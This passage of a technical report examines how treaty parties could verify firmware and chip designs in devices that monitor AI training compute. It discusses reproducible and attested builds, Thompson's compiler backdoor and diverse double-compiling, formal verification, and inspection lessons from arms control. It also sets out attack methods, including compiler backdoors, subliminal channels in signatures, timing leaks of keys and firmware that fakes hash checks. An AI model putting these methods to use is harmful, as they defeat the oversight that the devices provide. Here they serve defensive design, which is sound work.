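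The hardest case is firmware whose source code only the vendor has, such as most of Nvidia's GPU firmware. A vendor could let approvers read and build the source in a secure room. The approvers would distrust the vendor's computers, and the vendor would not want the approvers' computers to leave with its source. One solution would be for approvers to bring their own computers, leave them behind to be destroyed, and take away only the hash of the build. They could use that hash to check firmware outside the room only if the build were reproducible.

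Some vendors publish source code, including Intel for its TDX module, which manages protected virtual machines, and AMD for the SEV firmware on its secure processor. Wilde and colleagues tested programs that run on top of such firmware, so their results do not show whether an outsider can reproduce the firmware itself. One encouraging result is that Intel's SGX software for Linux was among the seven projects that matched without help. Another of the seven was TamaGo, a version of the Go programming language for code that runs without an operating system.

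OpenTitan and Caliptra are both open source, which removes the largest obstacle to reproducible builds for the guarantee processor's root of trust. But the chip's manufacturer may have added its own changes, so before relying on either design, states would want several outside builders to show that the published source compiles to the same bytes as the ROM_EXT or equivalent firmware in the chips on sale. Levsen's list of projects working on reproducible builds includes two that produce firmware: coreboot, which starts up PCs, and Trezor, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys.

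Open source can also help with the programs around the device. Drexel and colleagues found that Arch's package of fwupd, which many Linux computers use to install firmware updates, was not reproducible. They traced the cause to fwupd's source code and submitted a fix to its developers so that other systems could benefit too.

### Builds inside an attested environment

If a build cannot be made reproducible, a trusted execution environment (TEE) could attest to it instead. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a system from their company, Confidential.ai, that runs the build inside a protected virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor.

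1. The person requesting the build checks an attestation report from the virtual machine, to confirm that it is running the genuine Kettle software.
2. That person sends the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, so the computer's operator cannot read it.
3. Kettle builds the program and writes a record of the source version, libraries, tools, environment and hashes of the results.
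4. It puts a hash of this record into a new attestation report, which the processor signs.
5. Anyone can check the signature against AMD's or Intel's certificates and compare the hashes, without repeating the build.

This would let approvers use a build that produces different bytes each time. It might also help when the source code is secret, because inspectors could read the code in a vendor's secure room, note its hash and later confirm that the firmware came from that version, without keeping a copy.

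Kettle requires the parties to trust AMD or Intel, including the processor's firmware and the keys that certify it. Both companies are American, so a Chinese approver would face much the same problem as with Nvidia's attestation. Arko and Asad also exclude physical attacks by the hardware's operator from their threat model, but approvers would fear such an attack if the manufacturer ran the build in its own building. Placing the machine on neutral ground under joint guard would reduce the risk.

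Running the build on both an AMD and an Intel machine would add little if the build were not reproducible. The two files would differ, and nobody could tell whether one of them contained something extra.

A malicious build script could also tamper with the software that records the build, because both run inside the same protected machine. An earlier design by Hugenroth and colleagues runs the build in a sandbox to guard against this. Arko and Asad treat a similar sandbox as a longer-term goal for Kettle.

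Attested builds do not entirely remove the need for reproducible builds. Anyone checking a report has to know the correct measurement of the build system itself. Kettle's developers make that system reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from source and calculate the measurement. The parties would then need one reproducible build, of Kettle, instead of one for every firmware release.

### Accepting files that behave the same

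Another option is to relax the requirement for identical bytes. Wilde and colleagues distinguish bitwise reproducibility from semantic reproducibility, in which two files may differ as long as they behave identically. An approver would build its own copy, compare it with the manufacturer's file, and sign if every difference was harmless. The approver would have to use the hash of the manufacturer's file as its reference value, since its own file would have a different hash.

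The parties would then be trusting whoever judged the differences and the tool that displayed them. No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same, so somebody has to examine the cases that the tool cannot settle. A rearranged section of machine code is much harder to dismiss than a date in a text field, and Drexel and colleagues point out that a single changed bit can turn a safe program into an unsafe one. A state that wanted to hide a change from the others would make it look like a difference introduced by the compiler.

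Malka and colleagues argue that high reproducibility rates in Nix may make a looser standard unnecessary. That seems right for guarantee processor firmware, which engineers could design to be reproducible from the first version. For existing accelerator firmware, approvers may have to accept a written list of explained differences, each with a deadline for removal. They should at least be able to test each explanation themselves by changing the suspected cause, for example by building with the manufacturer's date and checking that the mismatch disappears.

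## Compilers and chip design tools as a source of hidden changes

Drexel and colleagues point out that reproducible builds cannot expose a malicious compiler, because every approver runs the same compiler and gets the same altered file.

A compromised compiler could recognise the code in a guarantee processor's firmware that compares a training run with the agreed limit, and make the comparison always succeed. Five approvers could read source code that contains no backdoor, build it with that compiler on their own machines, get identical hashes and sign. The inspecting party's reference value would also match the devices, because it came from the same compiler.

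### Thompson's compiler

Reading the compiler's source code as well would not solve the problem, as Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Developers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing copy to build the next one. Some of its behaviour can then pass from binary to binary without appearing in any source code.

His harmless example is the vertical tab, character number 11, which C programmers write as \v. To teach the C compiler this symbol, a developer first writes the number 11 in the compiler's source and builds it. The developer can then replace the 11 with \v, because the new binary can already translate it. From then on, the number is in the binary but not in the source.

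Thompson hid an attack in the same way. His altered compiler detected the source of the Unix login program and made the program accept a password he knew. A second alteration detected the compiler's own source and put both alterations into the new binary. Thompson could then delete them from the source, and every compiler descended from that binary would still contain them.

Wheeler (2009) reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this compiler attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the possibility ten years earlier, after examining the security of the Multics operating system. In 2009 researchers discovered an attack that had spread outside the laboratory. The Win32.Induc virus infected copies of the Delphi compiler, which then infected the programs they built.

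### Diverse double-compiling

Henry Spencer suggested a test for such attacks in an internet post in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out its assumptions and was the first to demonstrate it publicly. The test requires the compiler's binary, its source and a second compiler that is as independent of the first as possible.

1. They build the compiler's source with the original binary and confirm that they get the original binary back. This shows that they have the right source and settings.
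2. They build the same source with the second compiler. The new binary differs from the original, because the second compiler translates code in its own way.
3. They use this new binary to build the source again.
4. They compare the final result with the original, byte for byte.

Step 3 works because two correct compilers can turn a program that prints 2 + 2 into different files, but both files will print 4. In this test the program is itself a compiler, so its output is another binary. The original and the binary from step 2 come from the same source, so they should produce the same output.

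| Step | If the original is honest | If the original contains Thompson's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original builds its own source | Identical to the original | Identical to the original |
| Second compiler builds the source | Different file, same behaviour | Different file, without the attack |
| That file builds the source again | Identical to the original | Differs from the original |

Some developers build each compiler release with an older version. The testers then use the older version's source in step 2 and the current source in step 3, and reviewers have to read both.

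Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to prove two main results. The first is that if the files match, the original binary corresponds to its source. This assumes that the second compiler translates the source correctly, that the source describes a compiler that can build the next stage correctly, and that the testers' tools copy and compare files correctly. The second compiler may contain a back door, as long as the back door doesn't affect this translation.

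The second result is that an untampered compiler will produce a match. This result requires stronger assumptions, including that the compiler gives the same output every time and that its source doesn't rely on anything the programming language leaves undefined. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one, so it doesn't prove an attack.

A match doesn't show that the source is harmless either. An attacker could add malicious code to the source of version 2 and remove it from version 3. If developers built version 3 with version 2, the code could survive in version 3's binary. Wheeler's safest solution is to run the test on every release before using it to build another.

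### What happened in Wheeler's trials

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The resulting files didn't match because of a bug in how tcc handled certain numbers and two unused bytes that tcc never set to a fixed value. After he worked around both, the files were identical.

He then tested two small Lisp compilers, one of which a researcher had built to contain Thompson's attack. Both could rebuild themselves from the clean source, so both passed an ordinary self-test. Diverse double-compiling exposed the malicious one, and the differences between the files revealed the code that looked for a login program.

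The largest trial was on GCC, with Intel's C++ compiler as the second compiler. Wheeler had wanted to test the GCC binary supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora's developers had not recorded enough about how they built it, so he built his own. He used GCC 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler could not easily build several newer versions. The resulting files differed at first. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process reused a library from an earlier stage, although the documentation implied that it would rebuild the library. Once he corrected this, the files matched exactly.

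This trial left out the assembler, the linker and the operating system, any of which could also hide an attack. Wheeler suggests treating them as parts of the compiler and testing them together, which requires their source code too. Treaty parties would find it much easier to choose a small set of build tools at the start than to apply the test to whatever a manufacturer already uses.

### Why rival states can use the test well

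To defeat the test, an attacker has to put the same hidden change into the second compiler. Wheeler argues that this favours the defender, who can choose the second compiler late, use several, or write one and keep it secret. Two rival states are especially well placed because each can supply its own compiler, and neither has to trust the other's compiler or result. A hidden change would survive both tests only if both states' compilers contained it and it had exactly the same effect in each.

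The states could also make the test part of every firmware build. Each state would compile the agreed compiler's source with its own compiler, compile the same source again with the result, and use the second result to build the firmware. All the states should get the same compiler and the same firmware, and none would have to accept a compiler binary from another.

A state that reported a mismatch might refuse to share its secret compiler, but it could share the binary from step 2 and let the others repeat step 3. If the dispute continued, the parties could repeat the test with a third compiler that neither side had made.

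Independent compilers have become harder to find. Intel has replaced the compiler that Wheeler used with one based on LLVM, an open-source set of compiler components that many companies share, so compilers from two rival countries may contain much of the same code. A state could write its own compiler, which could be very slow and would only need to build one program, the compiler being checked. But modern GCC and LLVM are written in C++, which is much harder to support than C. A small compiler written in C would be a better choice for the treaty's firmware, even if it produced slower code.

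### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Bootstrapping reduces the need for an existing compiler. It starts with a binary small enough for a person to check every byte, then uses each tool to build a slightly more capable one until it produces a modern compiler.

The best-known chain begins with hex0, a program that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. GNU Guix, a free software distribution, announced in 2023 that it could build its collection of more than 22,000 packages for PC processors starting from a 357-byte version of hex0, which is 714 digits, or about half a page, when written out. The chain goes from hex0 to simple assemblers, a compiler for part of the C language, tcc, an old version of GCC and finally current versions.

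Besides the 357-byte binary, Guix's build used a running Linux system and a program of about 25 MB that managed the process. Another project, live-bootstrap, can start without an existing operating system. StageX, a newer collection of build tools, follows a similar chain and has several maintainers sign each package, which is close to what treaty approvers would do.

Rust, for example, takes extra work because each version of its compiler normally needs the previous version to build it. Volunteers wrote mrustc, a Rust compiler in C++, to break this loop, but builders still have to build every later version in order. Parties that wanted firmware in Rust would have to maintain that chain or accept a compiler binary from somebody else.

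Bootstrapping still requires trust in the processor that runs the first program. Wheeler recommends varying the equipment as well as the compiler, for example by using a computer older than the compiler under test. Rival states could use processors of different designs from different suppliers.

### From hardware description to chip

The guarantee processor's hardware also starts as source code. Engineers write a hardware description, a text that specifies the circuit's behaviour, and design tools convert it in two main stages. Synthesis turns the text into a network of simple logic elements, and place-and-route sets the position of each element and the wiring between them.

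For a custom chip, the design tools produce a layout file containing the shapes that the factory will print on each layer. For a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), they produce a configuration file. An FPGA is a chip with a grid of logic blocks and wires that the owner can connect in different ways after manufacture, and the configuration file determines what circuit it becomes.

Place-and-route tools usually search for a good arrangement from a random starting point, which is set by a number called the seed. If the parties use the same seed, tool version and settings, the tool will generally produce the same arrangement again. The output files may still differ because the common layout format GDSII and the headers of some FPGA configuration files store dates. Engineers can remove these dates much as they do in firmware.

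Most design tools are closed source, which is a bigger problem. Two states that run the same commercial tool may get identical files, but they cannot tell whether the tool inserted a hidden change. Diverse double-compiling doesn't help, because it requires the tool's source code.

Open tools are much easier to check because the parties can build them from source with a compiler they have already tested. Yosys does synthesis, and nextpnr does place-and-route for several FPGA families. They work best on fairly small Lattice chips, whose configuration formats volunteers have documented.

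Documented formats also let an approver convert a configuration file back into a circuit and use an equivalence checker, a program that tries to prove that two circuits have the same logic. Each state could write its own checker and would not have to trust the tool that made the file. The check might miss a circuit that has the right logic but leaks a key through its power use.

For custom chips, OpenROAD can produce a complete layout, and a few factories have published the design data it needs. Most of these open processes are at 130 or 180 nanometres, technology from around 2000. That may be good enough for a small root of trust but is unlikely to suit a processor that has to inspect all of an AI accelerator's traffic.

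Even a reproducible layout does not guarantee that the finished chip matches it. Factories adjust the shapes before printing them, and Wheeler notes that contracts may forbid designers from seeing these changes. He thinks diverse double-compiling could in principle be applied to chips, but testers would need a way to decide whether two chips are "equal" when real chips always have small defects. A match would also apply only to the tested chip. Inspectors would therefore have to compare samples of finished chips with the layout.

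### FPGAs with varied configurations

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's logic on FPGAs. Outsiders could audit the configuration, and the regular grid might make physical tampering easier to spot. They also suggest using many configurations that arrange the same logic differently, which would make many hidden circuits impractical.

The factory makes the FPGA before anyone decides where each function will go. Suppose a dishonest factory altered one of 1,000 regions to interfere with the check that a training run is within its limit. If each device put that check in a random region, the alteration would be in the right place on about one device in 1,000. On the others it would do nothing useful, or cause faults that might reveal it.

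The parties would have to prevent either the factory or the host from choosing the arrangement. They could each commit to a random number after the FPGAs had been delivered, then reveal the numbers together and combine them into a seed for each device.

Variation makes approval take more work, because every arrangement has its own hash. If one build took an hour, 1,000 arrangements would take one computer about six weeks, and 25 computers less than two days. Approvers could manage this for a planned release, but for an urgent patch they might need fewer arrangements. The tools would also have to be reproducible, or a state could hide a real change among the variants.

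Varying how a design is arranged on an FPGA does not protect the chip's fixed parts, including its input and output circuits, its built-in memory blocks and the circuit that loads the configuration. The loading circuit is particularly important. In 2020 German researchers reported a flaw in several Xilinx FPGA families that let an attacker read and change encrypted configuration files. Because the flaw was in the chip itself, Xilinx could not fix it with an update.

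Relying on open tools also constrains the choice of FPGA. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one of the 192 main computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. The FPGAs that open tools support best are far too small for that. A larger FPGA would probably require the manufacturer's closed tools, which would weaken the case for using an FPGA. A small FPGA could still run the code that checks signatures or compares totals with limits.

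An FPGA also gives the signing authority more power than a fixed processor does, because a new configuration can replace the processor itself as well as the code it runs. The parties would need to require at least as many signatures for a configuration as for firmware and to include its hash in the device's attestation reports.

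## Small and formally verified firmware

States that build the same source with tools they trust can be confident about which code a device runs, but that code may still contain mistakes. In 2014, researchers at Google and the security firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a missing check on the length of a message in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across the internet. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how the bug let attackers read secret keys from a computer's memory without leaving a trace. OpenSSL's source code was public, and a reproducible build would have copied the fault into every binary. A similar mistake in a guarantee processor could expose its attestation key.

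Formal verification is a computer-checked proof that code meets its specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, usually written in a mathematical language. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs that somebody tried, a proof covers every input that the specification allows.

Suppose a guarantee processor adds up the operations in its log and certifies a training run if the total is at most 10^26. Petrie and Aarne would store each chip's count in 12 bytes, which can hold numbers up to about 7.9 × 10^28. If the code also kept the total in 12 bytes, a larger total would wrap round past zero and could look small. No real training run would reach that size, but a faulty or compromised device might report such a number. Tests with totals just above and below 10^26 would not reveal this error. An attempted proof would fail, because the specification refers to the true sum,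 which the code doesn't always compute.

Engineers mostly use model checking or theorem proving to formally verify firmware. A model checker examines every state that a system, or a simplified description of it, can reach. A theorem prover checks a chain of logical steps that people write with the help of software. In either case, checking a finished proof takes much less work than producing one, so one country could pay for the proof and the others could check it on their own computers without trusting whoever wrote it.

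### What the device has to get right

The specification for a verification device would need at least these requirements:

1. **Authorised updates.** The device runs new firmware only if at least k current approvers have signed that exact file for that model, and the version is no older than the minimum stored on the device.
2. **Truthful reports.** Every measurement that the device signs is the hash of the code it is actually running, and answers the inspecting party's latest random number. The device signs a finding of compliance only if the agreed calculation, applied to the data it recorded, gives that result.
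3. **No leaks.** The device's messages depend on the host's data only through the agreed answer.

The rule against leaks is the hardest to state precisely because it concerns pairs of runs. If two training runs lead to the same answer, the device must send the same messages at the same times. For example, if the limit is 10^26 operations, nobody outside should be able to tell a run of 2 × 10^25 from one of 9 × 10^25. Malicious firmware could also leak the host's data through signatures, by replacing the random number that some algorithms use with a piece of that data. Ed25519 calculates that number from the key and the message, so a proof can account for every byte the device sends.

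### What engineers have proved so far

The best-known result is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each can access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in 2009 that they had proved its about 8,700 lines of C correct. The work took roughly 20 person-years, about 11 of them on the seL4 proof and the rest on tools and methods, and uncovered 144 bugs that earlier testing had missed. Later proofs showed that the kernel protects each program's data from the others and, on some processors, that the compiled binary matches the C, so users of those versions no longer had to trust the compiler.

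Tao, Rastogi and colleagues (2021, *DICE*) verified an implementation of the measured-boot scheme described earlier, in which a device derives its keys from a factory secret and a hash of its code. They proved that the program computes the right keys and certificates, has no memory errors and puts no secrets in its outputs. They also proved that secrets do not affect the order of its instructions or its pattern of memory access, which blocks attacks that infer keys from timing. The verified program started slightly faster than an ordinary hand-written version, partly because it used a different signature algorithm.

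DICE code is a good candidate for formal verification because it is hard to fix. Manufacturers often put the first stage in read-only memory, and changing the next stage changes the device's identity and invalidates its certificate.

But the first stage has only 205 lines of C, and the prototype also needed 853 lines of unverified chip-specific code. Some of that code uses the chip's own random number generator to create the device's secret when the device first starts. This could ease the earlier worry that a manufacturer keeps a copy of each secret, but only if reviewers can establish that the code does this.

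VRASED is an attestation design for tiny microcontrollers, by De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2018), in *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation*. The inspecting party sends a random number, and a program in read-only memory uses a secret key to compute a keyed hash of that number and the device's memory. The design assumes that malware controls all the other software. A small circuit therefore watches the processor and resets it if anything breaks a rule. This is the rule that protects the key:

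G { ¬(PC ∈ CR) ∧ R_en ∧ (D_addr ∈ KR) → reset }

PC is the address of the current instruction, CR is the region holding the attestation program, R_en means the processor is reading memory, D_addr is the address it is reading, and KR is the region holding the key. G means "at all times". Under this rule, the chip resets whenever any code other than the attestation program tries to read the key. Other rules force the attestation program to run from first instruction to last without interruption.

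A desktop computer checked all the circuit's rules in about 0.3 seconds, and the circuit made the processor only about 6% larger. The work also exposed a flaw in an older design called SMART, which assumed that a processor stops accepting interruptions the instant a program tells it to. Processors actually stop after a short delay, during which an attacker could have obtained the key.

VRASED would need changes before a treaty could use it. The inspecting party holds the same secret key as the device, so it could forge a report showing a violation, and a third country could not tell which of them had produced it. *CASU* (2022) also uses VRASED to check updates, computing the same kind of keyed hash over new software before installing it. A treaty device would need to check k-of-n signatures instead, and that check would need its own proof.

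| Project | Code | Size or cost of the proof | What the team proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 8,700 lines of C | About 20 person-years | The code matches its specification |
| DICE, first stage | 205 lines of C | 533 lines of source and proof, checked in 1 min 10 s | Correct keys, no memory errors, no leaked secrets |
| DICE, next stage | 5,051 lines of C | 24,241 lines of source and proof, checked in 11 min 9 s | The same, plus correct certificates |
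| VRASED | 4.5 kB of read-only memory and a small circuit | Circuit rules checked in 0.3 s | The key stays protected and attestation runs undisturbed |
| HACMS quadcopter, first phase | About 80,000 lines | 16 months of work by several teams | Memory safety and correct handling of messages |

Most of the source code for the second DICE stage, 16,564 lines, handles the certificate format. Treaty engineers could avoid much of that work by choosing a simpler format.

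Proofs may also make code harder for approvers to read. In a talk on verified DICE, Mihalcea argued that verified firmware should stay readable and maintainable, and asked whether current tools allow this. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security code on its GPUs' small processors. That verification doesn't help a state that cannot see the code or the specification.

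### Did HACMS produce unhackable software?

HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) was a programme by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to protect vehicles from hackers. In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the flexHEG concept, cited HACMS as proof that engineers can create software "completely free of exploitable bugs". He excluded supply-chain, electromagnetic and physical attacks from this claim. He argued that within software, a defender of unlimited ability beats an attacker of unlimited ability.

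The programme began by testing existing vehicles. A red team of professional hackers had six weeks with full access to the documents and source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. The team could take over a small quadcopter in flight and lock out its operator.

Researchers then rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, partly in a new language that rules out memory errors. They proved that the software was memory safe, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that arrived. After 16 months, the red team had another six weeks to attack the quadcopter and failed to break in. DARPA later moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two people.

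This is impressive, but it doesn't establish Dalrymple's claim. Memory safety removes a large class of bugs but not all of them, and six weeks of failed attacks is evidence of security but not proof. The red team's final account, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but adds that "vulnerabilities in these systems remained at the end of the program". Draper leaves the details to separate assessments of each vehicle, so the remaining weaknesses may have been in unverified parts or in areas outside the programme's aims.

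Draper also mentions that its testers found a replay attack by hand. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. Proving that a vehicle rejects unauthenticated messages does not rule out such an attack, because the recorded message is authentic.

Fisher and colleagues describe the premise of HACMS more modestly, as building systems significantly more secure than the norm. The programme supports that premise and shows that engineers can prove useful properties of tens of thousands of lines of code. Dalrymple is probably right that software with no exploitable bugs is possible in principle, at least for small programs whose developers know exactly what they want, but a treaty device has to do more than small programs can.

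### Splitting the guarantee processor

A program that checks signatures and reports hashes needs perhaps a few thousand lines of code, including the cryptography. The guarantee processor has a much bigger job. It would redo a random sample of the AI chip's work, ideally as fast as one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip, and interpret records of what the chip computed and where the data went. If the proof takes as much work per line as seL4's did, about 1.3 person-years per thousand lines, verifying 20,000 lines of checking code would take about 25 person-years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the processor itself would take 10 to 40 person-years.

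The parties could use a slower processor. At Petrie and Aarne's rough figure of 10 kernels (small GPU programs) per second, a host that misreports one kernel in every hundred would misreport 8,640 a day on each GPU. A processor that rechecks one kernel in 192, chosen at random, would catch about 45 of them a day. A processor a hundredth as fast would catch at least one on about a third of days, and almost certainly within two weeks. That delay is acceptable if the device only reports, but not if it has to stop a forbidden run.

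A slower processor could be simpler and easier to inspect. But it would still need code to redo every kind of calculation the GPU performs, so using one does little to reduce the work of proving the code correct.

A better solution is to divide the software into a small core and a large checker, so that only the core needs a complete proof. The core would handle updates, measure all the code including the checker, hold the attestation key and control the only route out of the device. The checker would examine the GPU's work and pass its conclusion to the core.

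*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) does something similar on a microcontroller that runs small AI models. It moves the model-running code out of the processor's most privileged area, which cuts the trusted code there by 95.64% and adds only 0.83 milliseconds to each run. The remaining trusted code can produce evidence that a particular program ran to completion on that device and gave a particular result. Engineers could verify this code once and reuse it for other programs. A bug in the model-running code could still produce a wrong result, but it would not endanger the keys or the update mechanism.

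Attestation has to be isolated from the application. HYDRA, an earlier attestation design, used the verified seL4 kernel but ran both in the same process, so a bug in the application could undermine the attestation even though the kernel was correct.

If the core works but the checker has a bug, the device still accepts only authorised updates and reports its code accurately, though its finding of compliance may be wrong. The parties could reduce that risk by writing the checker in a language that prevents memory errors, as the HACMS researchers did, or by having rival teams write two versions and comparing the results.

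The core can also limit leaks from a malicious checker by sending only one yes-or-no answer a day, at a fixed time. The checker can then leak at most one bit a day, so a 256-bit key would take more than eight months to escape. About half the answers would also report a violation by the host, which the host would notice. The core should fix the time because a checker that could choose among 1,000 possible moments to answer could leak about 10 more bits a day through timing, and the whole key in 24 days.

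This arrangement is useful for checkers that nobody could fully verify. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model running inside the device could review the device's logs. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for that task, but the core could limit the model's output to one of two answers.

Engineers can apply the same idea to existing equipment by placing a verified kernel underneath its software and moving the critical functions into separate compartments. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher compares this "cyber-retrofit" to strengthening an old building against earthquakes. The approach might suit a network card or server management module if its manufacturer cooperated.

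### Processors from the 1970s

A different approach is to make the whole device simple enough for people to understand every part of it. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University demonstrated this in 2019 with a prototype for nuclear disarmament. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it, but the radiation it emits can reveal secrets of its design. The prototype compares that radiation with a recorded template and reveals only whether they match.

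They used a 6502, a processor from 1975 that also powered the Apple II. It has about 3,500 transistors, and its features are hundreds of times larger than those on a modern chip, so inspectors can photograph the entire circuit. Nobody in 1975 could have known that the chip would be used to measure warheads, so a back door for that purpose is very unlikely.

A 6502 could not examine an AI chip's traffic. It runs at about 1 MHz and handles less than a million bytes per second, while a modern network card can carry 100 billion. Even cryptography would be slow. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues cite about 9 million processor cycles for a common elliptic-curve operation on a 16-bit microcontroller, and an 8-bit 6502 would probably need several times as many cycles and take a minute or more.

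An old processor like the 6502 might still handle a final step, such as comparing a total with a limit or releasing the daily answer. Finding enough old chips for every accelerator in a large data centre would be unrealistic, though. Companies still make versions of the 6502, but a newly made chip lacks the reassurance that age provides. One old processor for a whole site would be more practical, provided that the devices sending it data were also trustworthy.

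### Proofs written by AI

Dalrymple expects AI to make formal verification much cheaper, and results from 2025 suggest the same. In May 2025 Ye, Yan and colleagues published *VERINA*, a set of 189 small programming problems that require an AI model to write a program, a specification and a proof in the Lean proof language. With one attempt at each problem, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the problems but a successful proof for only 3.6%.

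In December 2025 *VeruSAGE*, by Yang and colleagues, reported much better results. The best combination of a model and supporting software completed more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems written in the language Rust. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because in the later study human experts had already written the specifications and divided the work into manageable steps, and the models could run the proof checker repeatedly and correct their mistakes. Both studies used 2025 models, so they probably understate what current ones can do.

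In early 2026, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reported that a colleague had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to rewrite the zlib compression library in Lean and prove that decompressing any compressed data returns the original. Kiran Gopinathan later tested the program with automatically generated inputs. He found no memory errors in the program's own code but one in Lean's runtime, the supporting code underneath every Lean program. He also found a way to crash the program through its archive-reading code, which had no proof.

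The parties to a treaty could check a proof themselves, so they would not need to trust the model that wrote it or the state that ran the model. They would have to make sure that the proof didn't assume what it was meant to establish, and proof tools can list every assumption. Proofs that take little work to produce would be particularly valuable for patches, since any change to the code may break the old proof. The parties' own experts would still have to decide what to prove, even if a model drafted the specification.

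### What a proof leaves out

A proof cannot correct a bad specification. A team could prove that its code follows Petrie and Aarne's k-of-n sketch exactly, and the device would still accept an old firmware version with a known bug, for the reason given earlier. The approvers should therefore review the specification at least as carefully as the code, and look for harmful behaviour that it would allow.

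Proofs also rest on assumptions about the machine. The VRASED paper lists seven, including that the compiler works correctly and that the processor behaves as documented. Engineers can remove some of these assumptions. For example, the C compiler CompCert is proven to produce output that matches the source, but no such compiler existed for the simple processor that VRASED used.

*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) describes attacks on VRASED and a similar design, Sancus, that succeeded despite the proofs because the real systems differed from the mathematical models. *Exceptions Prove the Rule* (Busi, Degano and colleagues) reports remaining side channels in an interrupt-handling mechanism that researchers had proved secure. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing or power use, that reveals secret data. Proofs make attackers look for weaknesses elsewhere,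 so the parties should still pay people to attack the finished device.

The DICE proof covers timing only in the C code, so an ordinary compiler could reintroduce timing differences. It does not cover power use or electromagnetic signals. Tao and colleagues also exclude attacks that disturb the chip's electronics or read its secrets with an electron microscope. Petrie and Aarne want pairs of processors to run the same instructions and compare results, which would catch many such disturbances but not a copied key.

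HACMS left out physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. Fisher and colleagues justify this by arguing that physical attacks are hard to carry out on many vehicles. That reasoning is weaker for a treaty, because the host may have thousands of devices in one building and years to study them.

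## Inspecting the devices that are installed

Hashes and proofs describe a file, but the device in the host's building could hold a different file and still give the answers the inspecting party expects. Attestation reduces this risk, but a device's reports are only as reliable as its hardware, so the parties also have to examine devices physically. The best evidence on how to do this comes from arms control, where inspectors have had the same problem with seismometers and radiation detectors, though none of that evidence involves AI chips.

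### Signed data from another state's territory

In the late 1970s Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed an unattended seismic station to detect nuclear tests from inside another country (Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties*). Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician there, worked on how both sides could trust its data. The inspecting party wanted to know that the host had not altered the readings, and the host wanted to read every message in case the station was also spying. Encrypting the data would have stopped the host from reading it. Adding a keyed hash to readable data would have let the inspecting party invent a violation, the weakness noted earlier in VRASED.

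*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) solves the problem by chaining together authentication channels contributed by different parties. Each party has to trust only its own part, everyone can read the data, and nobody can forge a record undetectably unless all the parties collude. Simmons considered the problem solved after nearly two decades, but he assumed that the data-collecting system itself was sound and studied only attempts to forge, alter or resend its data. In a guarantee processor, the firmware that produces the data is in doubt.

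Simmons also discovered that signatures can carry hidden data, through what he called a subliminal channel. Under one proposal, sensors would have shown how many of 1,000 silos held US missiles without revealing which ones. The Soviet Union had to be able to check the sensors' signatures, and the United States had to be unable to forge them. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify one silo, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Nobody used the scheme, but Simmons attributed this to its cost rather than the flaw (ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018)). A host cannot rule out such a channel just by seeing that the signatures leaving a guarantee processor are valid, so it needs to know what code the device is running as much as the inspecting party does.

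Stations in many countries monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, and sign their data with private keys kept on site. The treaty's organisation in Vienna certifies the matching public keys, and member states can obtain the data and check it themselves. The signature protects a reading only after it reaches the signing equipment, so seals and tamper sensors have to protect the seismometer and its cable. Replacing keys or faulty equipment is awkward at stations in Antarctica or on remote islands. Several stations record the same earthquake, so a false record from one would not match the others. AI monitors lack this check because a training run leaves no trace in other data centres.

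### Reading out the firmware

The simplest check is to request a hash of a device's stored firmware and compare it with the reference value. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, notes that inspectors can often check firmware cryptographically without opening the enclosure. But the firmware being checked produces the response, so altered firmware could keep a copy of the approved file in spare memory and hash that copy instead of itself. Including a fresh random number in each request does not prevent this, because the device can calculate a new response from the copy.

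The inspecting party can fill a device's spare memory with random data, then ask for a hash of everything stored. If the device has 16 MB of storage and the firmware takes up 6 MB, the inspecting party sends 10 MB of random data. The device cannot compress this data to make room for altered code, but it can usually compress the firmware. If the approved file shrinks to 4 MB, altered code could occupy the 2 MB this frees and unpack the original to compute the hash. The parties should therefore store the firmware already compressed. They should also disconnect the device during the test so that it cannot fetch a copy of the firmware from elsewhere.

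Inspectors could also remove the memory chip and read it with their own equipment if the memory is a separate part. Many security chips store firmware internally to protect it from attackers, which also stops inspectors from reading it this way.

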